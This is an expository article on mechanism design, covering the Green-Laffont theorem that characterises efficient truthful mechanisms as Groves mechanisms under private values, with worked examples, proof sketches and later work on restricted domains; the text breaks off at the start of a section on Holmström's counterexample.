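# The Green-Laffont theorem on efficient truthful mechanisms, and the missing counterpart for interdependent valuations

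## The problem of choosing well when only the agents know their values

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for a group decision when the people affected have information that the rule-maker lacks. A town considering a bridge does not know what it is worth to each resident, and a government selling a radio licence does not know which firm would get the most value from it. Either can ask, but people may distort their answers to benefit themselves. The problem is to find which rules always choose the decision with the greatest total value and also give each person a reason to answer honestly, and to determine whether all such rules can be described.

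For a large class of problems, we have a complete list of the rules that are both efficient and truthful. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved the Green-Laffont theorem, which says that when each person's valuation depends only on that person's own information, these rules are exactly the ones Theodore Groves had proposed. For valuations that also depend on what other people know, Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, recount proofs that in many settings no rule can be both efficient and truthful if it sets the decision and the payments at the same time. They also describe rules that avoid this problem by setting the payments later. Together, these results do not give a complete list of the rules that work.

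### Decisions, types and transfers

Take n people or firms, called agents, and a set of possible decisions. The letter x stands for one decision, such as "build the bridge" or "firm 3 gets the licence". Agent i has some private information, the agent's type θ_i, which may be one number or several (papers on auctions usually call it a signal). Plain θ stands for the types of all the agents together, and θ_−i for everyone's types except i's. The valuation v_i is the amount of money that the decision is worth to agent i. The transfer t_i is the money agent i receives, and it is negative if i pays. An agent's utility is then

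u_i = v_i + t_i.

Economists call this form quasilinear. Money counts one for one and there are no income effects, so an agent who becomes richer would still pay the same amount for the bridge. The assumption is strong for poor households or very large sums, but it is the reason adding up different people's valuations makes sense. If one decision has a larger total than another, those who gain from it could compensate the losers in cash and still be better off.

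The efficient decision, x*(θ), maximizes the sum of the agents' valuations, v_1 + … + v_n. If a single object is for sale, the efficient decision gives it to the agent who values it most. A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into a decision and a transfer to each agent. Because the sum excludes transfers, a mechanism can be efficient even if it leaves its organiser with a surplus or a deficit.

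A mechanism needs transfers to remove the incentive to misreport values, as a small example shows. Ann and Ben are considering a streetlamp that costs 100, and they would split the bill equally. The lamp is worth 70 to Ann and 40 to Ben, so after paying 50 each, Ann gains 20 and Ben loses 10. The total is positive, so installing the lamp is efficient. Suppose each of them reports a net gain or loss, and the lamp is installed if the two figures add up to more than zero. Ben can stop it by claiming a loss of 30. If Ann expects this, she can claim a gain of 200.

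Trading afterwards cannot be relied on to correct a bad decision when there are few traders, and American auctions of radio spectrum often drew only two or three serious bidders for a licence. Maskin's *Auctions and Efficiency* gives an example. A buyer who values a good at 1 has won it and believes the other buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. An offer to resell at price p succeeds with probability (2 − p)/2 and, if it succeeds, brings a gain of p − 1, so the best price to ask is 1.5. If the other buyer's valuation lies between 1 and 1.5, which happens a quarter of the time, the offer fails and the good stays with the buyer who values it less.

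The revelation principle lets a theorist study only direct mechanisms instead of every possible form of auction, ballot or bargaining. A direct mechanism asks each agent to report a type, then computes a decision x(·) and transfers t_i(·) from the reports. Whatever a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing strategy alone, a direct mechanism with honest reports can also achieve. The direct mechanism carries out, on each agent's behalf, the strategy that an agent of the reported type would have followed in the original equilibrium, so honest reports lead to the same outcome. An agent who could gain by lying could also have gained in the original mechanism by behaving like some other type, which the equilibrium rules out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the most general one to Roger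 Myerson.

The principle does not guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris (2009) point out in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* that a direct mechanism with an honest equilibrium may also have dishonest ones, with outcomes nobody wanted. Most work on efficient truthful mechanisms requires only that honesty be an equilibrium, and a separate literature addresses the problem of dishonest equilibria.

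### A painting and an oil tract

Someone who buys a painting for their own wall and never means to sell it knows what it is worth to them. Learning how much a rival bidder likes it wouldn't change that value. Economists call this the case of private values and write agent i's valuation as v_i(x, θ_i).

Companies bidding for the right to drill on an unexplored tract don't know how much oil is there, and each has hired its own experts to survey the ground. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) uses this example, and notes that a company that learned a rival's test results would probably revise its own estimate. Values are then interdependent, and each bidder's valuation becomes v_i(x, θ), which depends on everybody's types.

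Bergemann and Morris use a convenient formula for the interdependent case, in which agent i's valuation is i's own type plus γ times the sum of the others' types. If γ is zero, values are private. Suppose γ is one half and two oil companies' surveys of a tract give readings of 10 and 4. The tract is worth 12 to the first company and 9 to the second. If the second survey had read 8, the tract would have been worth 14 to the first company, even though its own survey was unchanged.

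Whether values are private or interdependent depends on more than the object being sold. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, list reasons why even a painting may not have private values: the buyer may resell it later at an unknown price, enjoy the prestige of owning something that other bidders admire, or doubt that it is genuine. They think private values fit best for consumer goods that don't last. Maskin goes further and calls interdependence the norm in practice. His example is a telephone company that surveys demand in a region, since its competitors would surely like to see the results.

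(Maskin's own term is "common values", which he uses for any such dependence. Other authors keep that term for the extreme case in which all the bidders share one and the same valuation. Efficiency is then trivial, because it makes no difference who gets the object.)

Interdependence also requires the organiser to know more. With private values, an agent can report its valuation directly, and nobody else needs to know how it arrived at it. With interdependent values, an oil company doesn't know its own valuation until it has seen the other companies' surveys, so the organiser of a direct mechanism must work out the valuations from everyone's reports. To do that, the organiser must know the functions v_i. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, regard this as a serious objection to using direct mechanisms in practice, and doubt that even the buyers would know so much about one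 another. The objection doesn't apply to using direct mechanisms to prove what is possible.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Nath and colleagues, like some other authors, call private values "independent valuations". Elsewhere in the literature, "independent" describes the agents' types and means that one agent's type carries no information about the others' types. Values can be private without types being independent, and vice versa.

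Types can be statistically dependent without valuations being interdependent, and vice versa. In Milgrom and Weber's painting example, a bidder may know exactly what the painting is worth to them and still reason that, because they find it unusually fine, other bidders probably value it highly too. Values are private here, but types are statistically dependent. In the model by Nath and colleagues, hospitals send medical work, such as reading scans, to outside experts. Each hospital privately knows how difficult its task is, and each expert privately knows their own skill. These types are statistically independent, but valuations are interdependent because each agent's benefit depends on the skills of the others who take part.

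William Vickrey, whose 1961 paper began the formal study of auctions, assumed that bidders' values are both private and statistically independent, and the phrase "independent private values" has lumped the two assumptions together ever since. The 1977 theorem needs only private values. It concerns rules under which honesty is best whatever the others report, so the probabilities of those reports don't matter. Milgrom and Weber make a similar point about Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy as long as each bidder knows that value. They use statistical independence to explain a different result, that the four most common kinds of auction bring the seller the same revenue on average.

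### Three strengths of honesty

There are three standard answers to how strong a reason a mechanism should give agents to be honest, presented here from the most demanding to the least. In what follows, r_i is agent i's report, r_−i is the reports of the others, and U_i(r_i, r_−i; θ) is agent i's utility under those reports when the true types are θ.

- A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (or strategy-proof) if honesty is best for each agent whatever the others report: U_i(θ_i, r_−i; θ) ≥ U_i(r_i, r_−i; θ) for every θ, r_i and r_−i.
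- It is *ex post incentive compatible* if honesty is best at every profile of types, provided the others are honest: U_i(θ_i, θ_−i; θ) ≥ U_i(r_i, θ_−i; θ) for every θ and r_i.
- It is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if honesty is best on average over the others' types, again provided the others are honest: E[U_i(θ_i, θ_−i; θ) | θ_i] ≥ E[U_i(r_i, θ_−i; θ) | θ_i] for every θ_i and r_i.

Each condition implies the next. The first holds for every report the others could make, including their honest ones, so it implies the second. The second is an inequality that holds at every profile of types, so it also holds on average, whatever the agent's beliefs about the profiles, and this is the third. The converses fail in general.

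With private values, though, the first two conditions coincide. Agent i's valuation then does not depend on the others' true types, so the others affect i only through their reports. Ex post incentive compatibility makes honesty best for i whenever the others report honestly. Any report they might make would be honest for some type, so honesty is best for i whatever they report.

When values are interdependent, an agent who lies about their type also distorts the mechanism's estimate of what the decision is worth to everyone else. Bergemann and Morris work through an example in which the agents choose how much of a public good to provide, with valuations that follow the γ formula and transfers that generalize those of Groves. These transfers make honesty ex post incentive compatible for every γ of zero or more. Suppose there are two agents, γ is one half, and the second agent understates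 their type by 0.2. The first agent's best reply is to overstate by 0.1 (γ times the other's lie), which corrects the mechanism's estimate of the first agent's valuation. Honesty is therefore a best reply when the other agent is honest, but it is a best reply to a lie only when γ = 0. A similar problem arises in auctions. According to Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, the known generalizations of Vickrey's auction to interdependent values keep honesty and efficiency but generally lose dominant strategies.

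This is why work on interdependent values often settles for the ex post condition. The Bayesian condition is easier to meet, but it depends on what agents believe about each other, which an organiser can rarely observe. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) gives that sensitivity as the reason to want a more robust condition. *Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2003) shows that if utility is quasilinear and transfers are unrestricted, a decision rule that is achievable in the Bayesian sense under every possible set of beliefs is also achievable ex post. The equivalence can fail if the transfers must balance.

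Even the ex post condition can be too strong when agents can refuse to participate. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) describes a buyer and a seller with interdependent values for whom the only mechanism that is ex post incentive compatible and never leaves either of them worse off is the one with no trade and no payment.

### The two halves of a characterization

A characterization states that a mechanism is efficient and truthful if and only if it belongs to a particular family. The existence half is the claim that every mechanism in the family works, and the uniqueness half is the claim that no other mechanism does. For private values, Holmstrom (1979) credits Groves with the scheme itself, Groves and Martin Loeb with the proof that it makes honesty a dominant strategy, and Green and Laffont with the proof that no other scheme does so when agents' preferences may take any form. *Endogenous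 shareholding auctions* (2026) asserts both halves when it describes the efficient and strategy-proof mechanisms as "precisely" the Groves mechanisms.

"Uniqueness" here means that every efficient, truthful mechanism belongs to one family, whose members make the same decision but differ in their transfers. This helps in proving that something can't be done. Suppose a town wants an efficient, truthful rule whose transfers also add up to zero. If no member of the family has transfers that add up to zero, then no such rule exists. If the town knew only that efficient, truthful mechanisms exist, the failure of every known one would not rule out an undiscovered one that works.

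With interdependent values, an efficient truthful mechanism may not exist. Dasgupta and Maskin show that, under standard conditions, a generalized Vickrey auction is efficient if a single number can summarize each buyer's information. They also show that in general no auction is efficient if the summary requires several numbers. The question of uniqueness arises only when an efficient truthful mechanism exists, and uniqueness may then hold in a particular model. In Bergemann and Morris's public-good example, the transfers that make truthful reporting ex post incentive compatible are unique up to a constant.

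## Groves mechanisms and the proof that there are no others, 1961 to 1977

The mechanisms in the Green-Laffont theorem came from work on three separate problems. William Vickrey studied markets with too few traders, Edward Clarke studied how to pay for public goods, and Theodore Groves studied managers who mislead their head office. Each arrived at a payment that makes people bear the effect of their own report on everyone else. By the mid-1970s a single formula covered all three schemes, and economists could ask whether there were any efficient, truthful mechanisms it didn't cover.

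### Vickrey's marketing agency

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey imagined a public agency that handles every sale of some standard good. The buyers and sellers are few enough that each could move the price by holding back. The agency asks every seller for a supply curve (how much they would sell at each price) and every buyer for a demand curve. The price at which total supply equals total demand determines how much each trades. But for each successive unit, the agency pays a seller the price that would have cleared the market if that seller had stopped at that unit and everyone else had behaved competitively.

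Suppose buyers together want 12 − p units at a price of p, and each of two sellers would supply p units because its marginal cost equals its output. The market clears at a price of 4, where each seller supplies 4 units and would earn 16. Vickrey's rule instead pays a seller, for each additional unit, the price at which the market would clear if that seller stopped there. That price is 6 − r/2 after r units, so the payment per unit falls from 6 to 4 and totals 20. A seller who exaggerated its costs and so supplied only 3 units would save 3.5 in costs but lose 4.25 in payments.

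The two sellers receive 40 between them, while the buyers pay at most 32, so the agency loses at least 8. Buyers large enough to move the price pay less, under a rule that mirrors the sellers'. Vickrey doubted that the scheme could ever justify its cost. He also objected that it gives large firms better terms than small ones and rewards them for merging. He looked for cheaper versions, but found that every change that saved money either relied on outside information about the right price or gave traders a reason to misreport again. He offered no proof, but this finding comes close to the uniqueness half of the theorem proved sixteen years later.

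The prospects are better when only one item is for sale. For that case Vickrey proposed a sealed-bid second-price auction. Bidding less than the item is worth to them can't lower the price a bidder pays if they win, and it risks losing a profitable purchase. Bidding more adds a chance of winning only when the price exceeds the item's worth. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, which would not be an improvement because bidders would then bid above their values.

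### Clarke's charge for public goods

A public good, such as street lighting, comes in one quantity for everybody. If a town taxes residents in proportion to the benefit they report, they will understate that benefit. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, proposed that the town first assign each resident a share of the cost of every unit, with the shares adding up to the full cost. Residents then report how much they would pay for additional units, and the town increases the quantity until their combined willingness to pay for a little more equals the cost of providing it.

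Each resident's bill has a fixed charge and a variable charge. To set the fixed charge, the town works out the quantity it would have chosen if it had used the resident's assigned share of the cost in place of the resident's report. The resident pays the assigned share of the cost of that quantity. The variable charge is the extra cost of moving from that quantity to the actual one, minus what the other residents say the move is worth to them. If the move is a reduction, the variable charge is a rebate.

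In an example with two residents, each unit costs 10 and each resident's assigned share is 5. With q units already in place, the first resident would pay 9 − q per unit for a little more, and the second would pay 7 − q. Their combined willingness to pay equals the cost at q = 3. Without the first resident's report, the town would have chosen 2 units, so the first resident pays a fixed charge of 10 and a variable charge of 5.5. Without the second resident's report, the town would have chosen 4 units, so the second resident pays a fixed charge of 20 and gets 4.5 back. Each bill comes to 15.5, which is half the cost of 3 units plus 0.5. The extra 0.5 equals the loss each resident's report causes the other by moving the quantity away from the level the other would have chosen at a price of 5.

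The bills add up to 31 and the lighting costs 30. In Clarke's scheme, contributions always cover the cost and usually exceed it. His analysis assumes that the town distributes the expected excess as a lump sum before anyone reports, so nobody can influence their share. It also assumes that demand for the public good doesn't change with income, which is another form of the quasilinear assumption.

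### Groves's managers

In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves considered a conglomerate whose divisions are linked only by its head's decisions, such as how to divide a scarce resource. Each manager knows the conditions in their own division and reports them to the head. Managers who care only about their own division's profit may lie to get more of the resource.

Groves first examined two familiar remedies. The head can pay a wage only to managers who do the right thing, but must then know what the right thing was. Or the head can give each manager a share of the whole firm's profit, but must then observe the actual profits, and one manager's blunder lowers everyone's pay. Under Groves's own scheme, managers keep their division's profit and also receive a sum equal to the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, based on all the reports, minus a constant. A manager's total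 income is then the firm's expected profit minus a constant, so what is best for the firm is also best for the manager. In his example of identical divisions sharing a scarce resource, the payments work like a price for the resource with a quantity discount.

This first version made honesty an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because the head calculates expected profits assuming that the other managers have reported as they should. Groves also had to assume that conditions in different divisions were statistically independent. Otherwise, when the head passes on one manager's message, another manager might learn more from it than the head does.

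Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, obtained dominance in a simpler setting, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*. A central agency provides an input that several firms all use, and it knows only the revenue functions that the firms report. A firm's revenue function states how much it would earn from each possible amount of the input, so the agency has nothing left to estimate and can pay each firm the revenue that the others' reported functions give at the chosen amount. According to Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), Clarke had already proved dominance for the case where a single number describes each person's valuation.

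### The general formula

From here on, an agent's type is the whole valuation function. Agent i's report r_i gives a value r_i(x) for every possible decision x, and it is honest if r_i = v_i. Let S_i(x) be the total value that everyone except i reports for x. The efficient decision x*(r) maximizes r_i(x) + S_i(x), and a Groves mechanism pays agent i

t_i(r) = S_i(x*(r)) + h_i(r_−i).

The term h_i can depend on the other agents' reports in any way, but not on agent i's own report. It can be zero, and it can differ from one agent to another.

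Honesty is a dominant strategy under this formula, and the proof is short. Whatever anyone reports, agent i's utility is

v_i(x*(r)) + S_i(x*(r)) + h_i(r_−i).

Agent i can't change h_i, so it wants the decision that maximizes v_i(x) + S_i(x). An honest report makes the mechanism maximize that sum. A lie makes it maximize a different sum, and the resulting decision is either the same or worse for agent i. The argument takes S_i as given, so it holds whether or not the others are telling the truth.

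The simplest member of the family sets every h_i to zero, and it is very expensive. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, studied this version for a single yes-or-no project. If the project goes ahead, each person receives the sum of everyone else's reported values, so the payments to n people add up to n − 1 times the project's total value. In a town of 1,000 people with a project worth 50,000, that is almost 50 million. Asking only a random sample of the town saves money but risks a wrong decision. Green and Laffont found that, for large populations, the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population.

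The pivot mechanism turns these subsidies into charges. It sets

h_i(r_−i) = −max_x S_i(x),

so that agent i pays the difference between the best the others could have done without i and what they get from the actual decision. Agents whose reports don't change the decision pay nothing. In Vickrey's auction, a rival who values the item at 5 would have had it if the winner had stayed away, so the winner pays 5. Clarke's charge is the same idea with the assigned cost shares added, and for that reason some authors call the pivot mechanism the Clarke mechanism.

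### A footpath worth 6 to Ann and −4 to Ben

Suppose Ann and Ben's town is considering a footpath. After paying an equal share of the cost, Ann would gain 6 and Ben would lose 4. The total is 2, so the town should build it.

Under the pivot mechanism, both report honestly and the town builds the path. Without Ann's report, the town would have considered only Ben's −4 and built nothing. Her report therefore leaves Ben 4 worse off, so she pays 4 and still gains 2. Without Ben's report, the town would have built the path anyway, so he pays nothing. He also receives nothing, so the path leaves him 4 worse off. The mechanism picks the decision with the larger total value, but it doesn't compensate those who lose from it.

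The town now holds 4 that it has no use for. If the town gave the money to Ben, he would have a reason to claim a loss of 5.9, because the path would still be built and he would collect the 5.9 that Ann paid. If the town split the money equally, Ben would still gain from the same lie, collecting 2.95 instead of 2. If the town returned the money to Ann, she could exaggerate without paying for it. She could value the path at only 3, report 10 and have it built, although the total value would be −1.

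The town could promise Ann and Ben a fixed sum each before they report, as Clarke suggested, because their reports would not change it. But the two payments would add up to the amount collected only by luck. To keep both of them honest, the town has to give the actual surplus to somebody else.

### Why there are no others

Laffont and Green proved the uniqueness half as their Theorem 3. Suppose each agent may have any valuation function over the set of decisions. If a direct mechanism always chooses an efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy for every agent, then it is a Groves mechanism. In symbols, for each agent i there is a function h_i of the others' reports alone such that

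t_i(r) = S_i(x*(r)) + h_i(r_−i) for every r.

With infinitely many decisions, "any" needs a small qualification so that a best decision exists. It is enough for the set of decisions to be closed and bounded and for every valuation to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a decision is never below the limit of its values at nearby decisions.

The proof fixes the others' reports and looks at how agent i's transfer can vary with i's own report. It has two steps.

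**Step 1 shows that reports leading to the same decision must bring the same transfer.** Suppose that, with the others' reports fixed, agent i's reports a and b both lead to decision x, but b brings a larger transfer. If a is i's true valuation, i can get the same decision and more money by reporting b, so honesty is not dominant. With the others' reports fixed, i's transfer therefore depends only on the decision and can be written t_i(x).

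An auction in which the winner pays their own bid fails this test. A bidder who would win with a bid of either 10 or 8 pays less by bidding 8, although the decision is the same.

**Step 2: transfers for different decisions must differ by the difference in the others' reported value.** The claim is that, for any two decisions x and y,

t_i(x) − t_i(y) = S_i(x) − S_i(y).

Suppose this fails. Then t_i(x) − S_i(x) differs from t_i(y) − S_i(y). Label the decisions so that x has the larger of the two amounts, and call the gap g. Choose a positive number ε smaller than g, and give agent i the following valuation:

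- v_i(x) = −S_i(x)
- v_i(y) = −S_i(y) + ε
- at every other decision, a value so low that the total is negative.

The total value is 0 at x, ε at y and negative everywhere else. An efficient mechanism must therefore choose y if i is honest. Agent i's utility is then

v_i(y) + t_i(y) = t_i(y) − S_i(y) + ε.

Agent i could instead send a report that leads to x, for instance by claiming an enormous value for x. The utility from doing so is

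v_i(x) + t_i(x) = t_i(x) − S_i(x),

which is larger by g − ε. The lie pays, so the mechanism doesn't make honesty dominant, contrary to the assumption. The gap g must therefore be zero.

Therefore t_i(x) − S_i(x) is the same number for every decision x. It may depend on the others' reports, which the proof held fixed, but not on i's. If we write this number as h_i(r_−i), the transfer is t_i(x) = S_i(x) + h_i(r_−i), which is the Groves form.

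The valuation in Step 2 has isolated spikes at x and y, which upper semicontinuity permits. If agents can have only continuous valuations, the proof still works with one that makes the total value fall steadily with distance from y, from ε at y to zero at x. The mechanism must still choose y, and agent i still gains by forcing x.

### What goes wrong with a price of 7

A single item is for sale, and a rival bidder has reported a value of 5. Under the Groves formula, winning must cost a bidder exactly 5 more than losing. Suppose the seller charges 7 instead, but still promises to give the item to whoever values it most. The valuation from Step 2, with ε = 1, gives these figures:

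| | Rival gets the item | Bidder gets the item |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's reported value | 5 | 0 |
| Transfer to the bidder | 0 | −7 |
| Bidder's valuation | −5 | 1 |
| Total value | 0 | 1 |
| Bidder's utility | −5 | −6 |

The choice between winning and losing depends only on the difference between the bidder's two values. We can therefore add 5 to both and treat this as an ordinary bidder who values losing at 0 and winning at 6. The bidder should win, since 6 is more than the rival's 5. But winning at a price of 7 would mean a loss of 1, so the bidder reports a value below 5 and the item goes to the rival.

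A price below 5 attracts some bidders who should lose. If the seller charges 3, a bidder who values the item at 4 will claim a value above 5, win and make a profit of 1, although the rival values the item more. Charging the third-highest bid fails in the same way when rivals bid 5 and 3. This rule satisfies Step 1, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, but the winner pays less than the value the others lose. Since a price above 5 drives away some bidders who should win, the price must be exactly 5.

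### Using uniqueness to rule things out

Groups can still manipulate a mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy for each individual. Green and Laffont, in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, give an example with three people whose net values for a project are −3, 1 and 1. Honest reports add up to −1, so the project is rejected. If the two supporters each report 3, the project goes ahead under the pivot mechanism and neither pays anything, because each one's exaggeration keeps the other's report from being decisive. The plan is risky because if the opponent reports −5 instead of −3, the project still goes ahead but each supporter pays 2 for something worth 1 to them.

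Green and Laffont used the characterization to prove that no choice of h_i prevents this for coalitions of any fixed size above one. For the case of two colluders, suppose that in an efficient mechanism for a yes-or-no project, no agent can gain by lying alone, and agents 1 and 2 can't gain by lying together. Suppose also that everyone else reports a value of zero. By the theorem, if the project goes ahead, agent 1 receives r_2 + h_1(r_2) and agent 2 receives r_1 + h_2(r_1). If it doesn't, they receive h_1(r_2) and h_2(r_1).

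Now treat the pair as one agent and apply the theorem again. The others place no value on either decision, so the pair's combined transfer must be some constant H whatever the two report. This gives

- r_1 + r_2 + h_1(r_2) + h_2(r_1) = H if the project goes ahead
- h_1(r_2) + h_2(r_1) = H if it does not.

Let each agent report either 1 or −1. If both report 1, the project goes ahead and h_1(1) + h_2(1) = H − 2. If both report −1, it doesn't, and h_1(−1) + h_2(−1) = H. If one reports 1 and the other −1, the reports cancel, so both conditions say the same thing: h_1(−1) + h_2(1) = H and h_1(1) + h_2(−1) = H. Adding the first two equations gives 2H − 2 for the sum of all four h terms. Adding the other two gives 2H for the same sum. No choice of h_1 and h_2 can satisfy both. (With H = 0 and no other residents, the same equations rule out transfers between Ann and Ben that always add up to zero.)

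Green and Laffont found that, when values are drawn from a normal distribution, the chance that a fairly small coalition can gain any given amount per member under the pivot mechanism goes to zero as the population grows.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

Each assumption of the theorem does identifiable work in the proof, and most later research drops or weakens one of them.

- *Quasilinear utility.* Step 2 weighs a gap in transfers against a gap in valuations. This works only if a given sum of money is worth the same to the agent under every decision. Step 1 needs much less, only that agents prefer more money to less.
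- *Private values.* Step 2 gives agent i a new valuation while S_i stays where it was. With interdependent values, a new type for agent i would also change what the decisions are worth to everyone else. S_i would then move with i's report, and a transfer based on it would give i a new reason to lie.
- *A very large set of valuations.* Step 2 makes up a valuation to suit the mechanism under attack, so the set must contain it. Holmström points out that the 1977 proof depends crucially on this. If the bidder in the auction example could be worth only 4 or 10, a price of 7 would do no harm, and later papers worked out how far the set can shrink before uniqueness fails.
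- *Dominant strategies.* Both steps fix one set of reports by the others and find a lie that pays against it. If honesty has to be best only on average, a gain against some reports can cancel a loss against others, and neither step goes through.
- *Exact efficiency.* The number ε can be tiny, so the mechanism has to choose y even when its total value barely exceeds that of x. A seller who will sell to the bidder only at a value of 7 or more can charge 7 and still get honest reports. The price of doing so is that a bidder worth 6 goes home without the item.

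### Mechanisms that don't ask for valuations

Theorem 3 covers direct mechanisms, in which agents report their valuations. In many real procedures, agents do something else, such as deciding when to drop out of an ascending auction as the price rises. Theorems 5 and 6 of Laffont and Green extend the characterization to mechanisms with messages of any kind. Green and Laffont later summarized the extension by saying that any mechanism that makes efficient decisions and gives every agent a dominant strategy is "isomorphic to a Groves mechanism", meaning that it is a Groves mechanism with the messages relabelled.

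By the revelation principle, any such procedure has a direct version with the same decisions and transfers, in which honesty is dominant because the agents' original strategies were dominant. Theorem 3 applies to the direct version, so the transfers in the original procedure must also follow the Groves formula when agents play their dominant strategies.

In an ascending auction, for example, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to them should stay in until the price reaches that value, whatever the others do. The last remaining bidder wins at the price where the second-to-last dropped out, which is the second-highest value. Vickrey had designed his sealed-bid auction to be logically equivalent to this procedure. By the extended theorem, any bidding or negotiating procedure, however elaborate, must use Groves transfers if its result is efficient and every participant has a dominant strategy.

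### Income effects

In an appendix, Green and Laffont drop the assumption of quasilinear utility and let a person's willingness to pay for a decision depend on how much money they have. They show that no mechanism is then both efficient and truthful in dominant strategies for all such preferences, so there are none to characterize.

Transfers can change which decision is efficient. Suppose two neighbours would each gain 3 from a shared boathouse, after paying their part of the cost. A Groves mechanism with h_i = 0 approves the boathouse and pays each of them 3, the other's reported value. Suppose also that anyone with 3 more to spend would rather rent a boat elsewhere, and would then see the boathouse as a net loss of 1. Once the neighbours have been paid, both would prefer to keep the money and cancel the project. The decision to build was efficient given their wealth before the transfers,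 but not given their wealth afterwards. Quasilinear utility rules out such cases by making each person's valuation the same at every level of wealth.

The impossibility covers a broad class of preferences and decisions, but it doesn't apply to some narrower problems. Vickrey's auction of a single item still works when bidders' willingness to pay depends on their wealth, provided they care only about their own money and whether they get the item. If the price is 5, a bidder who would pay up to 6 prefers to win, and one who would pay up to 4 prefers to lose. The result is also efficient, because the winner and the rival couldn't agree on a resale price. The winner prefers having the item at 5 to having neither the item nor the expense, so they wouldn't resell it for 5 or less, and the rival won't offer more than 5.

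## How rich the set of possible valuations must be, 1978 to 2026

The 1977 uniqueness proof relies on odd agents, such as one whose valuation spikes at two isolated decisions. Nobody values street lighting like that, since a resident who would be happy with either 40 or 42 lamps won't regard 41 as a disaster. If a town can rule out valuations with such spikes, the proof no longer applies, and some mechanism outside the Groves family might be efficient and truthful for its actual residents.

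An agent's domain is the set of valuations the agent might have. The existence half of the theorem holds on every domain, because shrinking the domain only reduces the number of false reports an agent can make. The uniqueness half may fail on a smaller domain, because truthfulness then places fewer constraints on the mechanism.

### Valuations that change gradually into one another

Walker (1978), in *A Note on the Characterization of Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences*, studied the case economists use most, in which the decision is a quantity or a list of quantities and agents can have any concave valuation. Concave roughly means that each additional lamp is worth no more than the one before. According to Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, Walker proved that the Groves mechanisms are still the only efficient and truthful ones in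 this case, so uniqueness doesn't require allowing non-concave valuations.

Holmström found a more general reason for this a year later. Take any two valuations v and v′ that agent i might have. A domain is *smoothly connected* if, for every such pair and whatever the others report, there is a family of valuations v(x; y), one for each y from 0 to 1, with these properties:

- The family starts at v when y = 0 and ends at v′ when y = 1, and all its members belong to the domain.
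- At each decision x, the value v(x; y) has a derivative with respect to y.
- A single number K limits the size of this derivative at all the decisions that the efficient rule picks along the way.

On such a domain, every efficient mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy is a Groves mechanism. With the others' reports fixed, let h be agent i's transfer minus the others' reported value of the decision. Any transfer can be written this way if h may depend on i's own report. The mechanism is a Groves mechanism if h does not depend on that report, so the question is when h must be constant.

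Suppose i's true valuation is the one at y, but i reports the one at y′. Let L(y′, y) be the total value that this lie wastes by leading to the wrong decision. L is never negative, because the efficient rule maximizes total value when i is honest. The lie changes agent i's utility by h(y′) − h(y) − L(y′, y), so honesty is best only if

h(y′) − h(y) ≤ L(y′, y) for every y and y′.

The rest of the argument shows that h has no room to vary.

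**The waste is small for small lies.** Consider two opposite lies, one by an agent at y who reports y′ and one by an agent at y′ who reports y. When we add the amounts they waste, the other agents' values cancel, leaving only how much agent i's own value of two fixed decisions changes between y and y′. This is at most 2K|y′ − y|. Neither lie wastes a negative amount, so each wastes at most 2K|y′ − y|. So h also changes by at most this amount, which makes it Lipschitz and therefore differentiable almost everywhere.

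**The slope of h is zero.** When the report stays at y and the true valuation z varies near it, the waste L(y, z) is never negative and is zero at z = y. It therefore has a minimum there, and at almost every y its slope there is zero. This makes the waste from a small lie tiny even relative to the size of the lie. If h had a nonzero slope at y, an agent whose true valuation was slightly to one side of y could report y and gain more from h than the waste.

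**A Lipschitz function with zero slope almost everywhere is constant.** The bound K is essential because some continuous functions that are not Lipschitz rise from 0 to 1 even though their slope is zero almost everywhere.

People most often use the corollary for convex domains. A domain is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its valuations. The averages (1 − y)v + yv′ then form the required path, and the derivative with respect to y is v′ − v, which is bounded if the valuations are. An average of two concave valuations is concave, so the corollary covers Walker's case. It also covers a single-item auction in which a bidder's value may be any number from 0 to 10.

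### A bidder worth either 0 or 10

Now suppose the bidder's value can't lie between 0 and 10, and a rival has again reported a value of 5. The Groves price is 5, but a price of 7 also works, because a bidder who values the item at 10 will pay it and one who values it at 0 won't. Any price from 0 to 10 is efficient and truthful.

In the proof, each possible lie wastes 5, so h can differ by up to 5 between the two reports. More possible values would narrow the range of prices. If the bidder's value could also be 4 or 6, the price would have to lie between 4 and 6. If every value in the interval is possible, the price must be the Groves price of 5.

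A smaller domain doesn't always allow more non-Groves mechanisms, though. If the bidder's value can only be 10, h has no other report to vary with, so every transfer counts as a Groves transfer. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, credit a referee with a related warning that shrinking the domain leaves fewer lies to deter but also fewer distinct mechanisms.

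### Ann's bus stop

A domain can have no gaps and still not be smoothly connected. Holmström gave an example of such a domain where uniqueness fails, and a kink in the valuation is enough to cause the failure.

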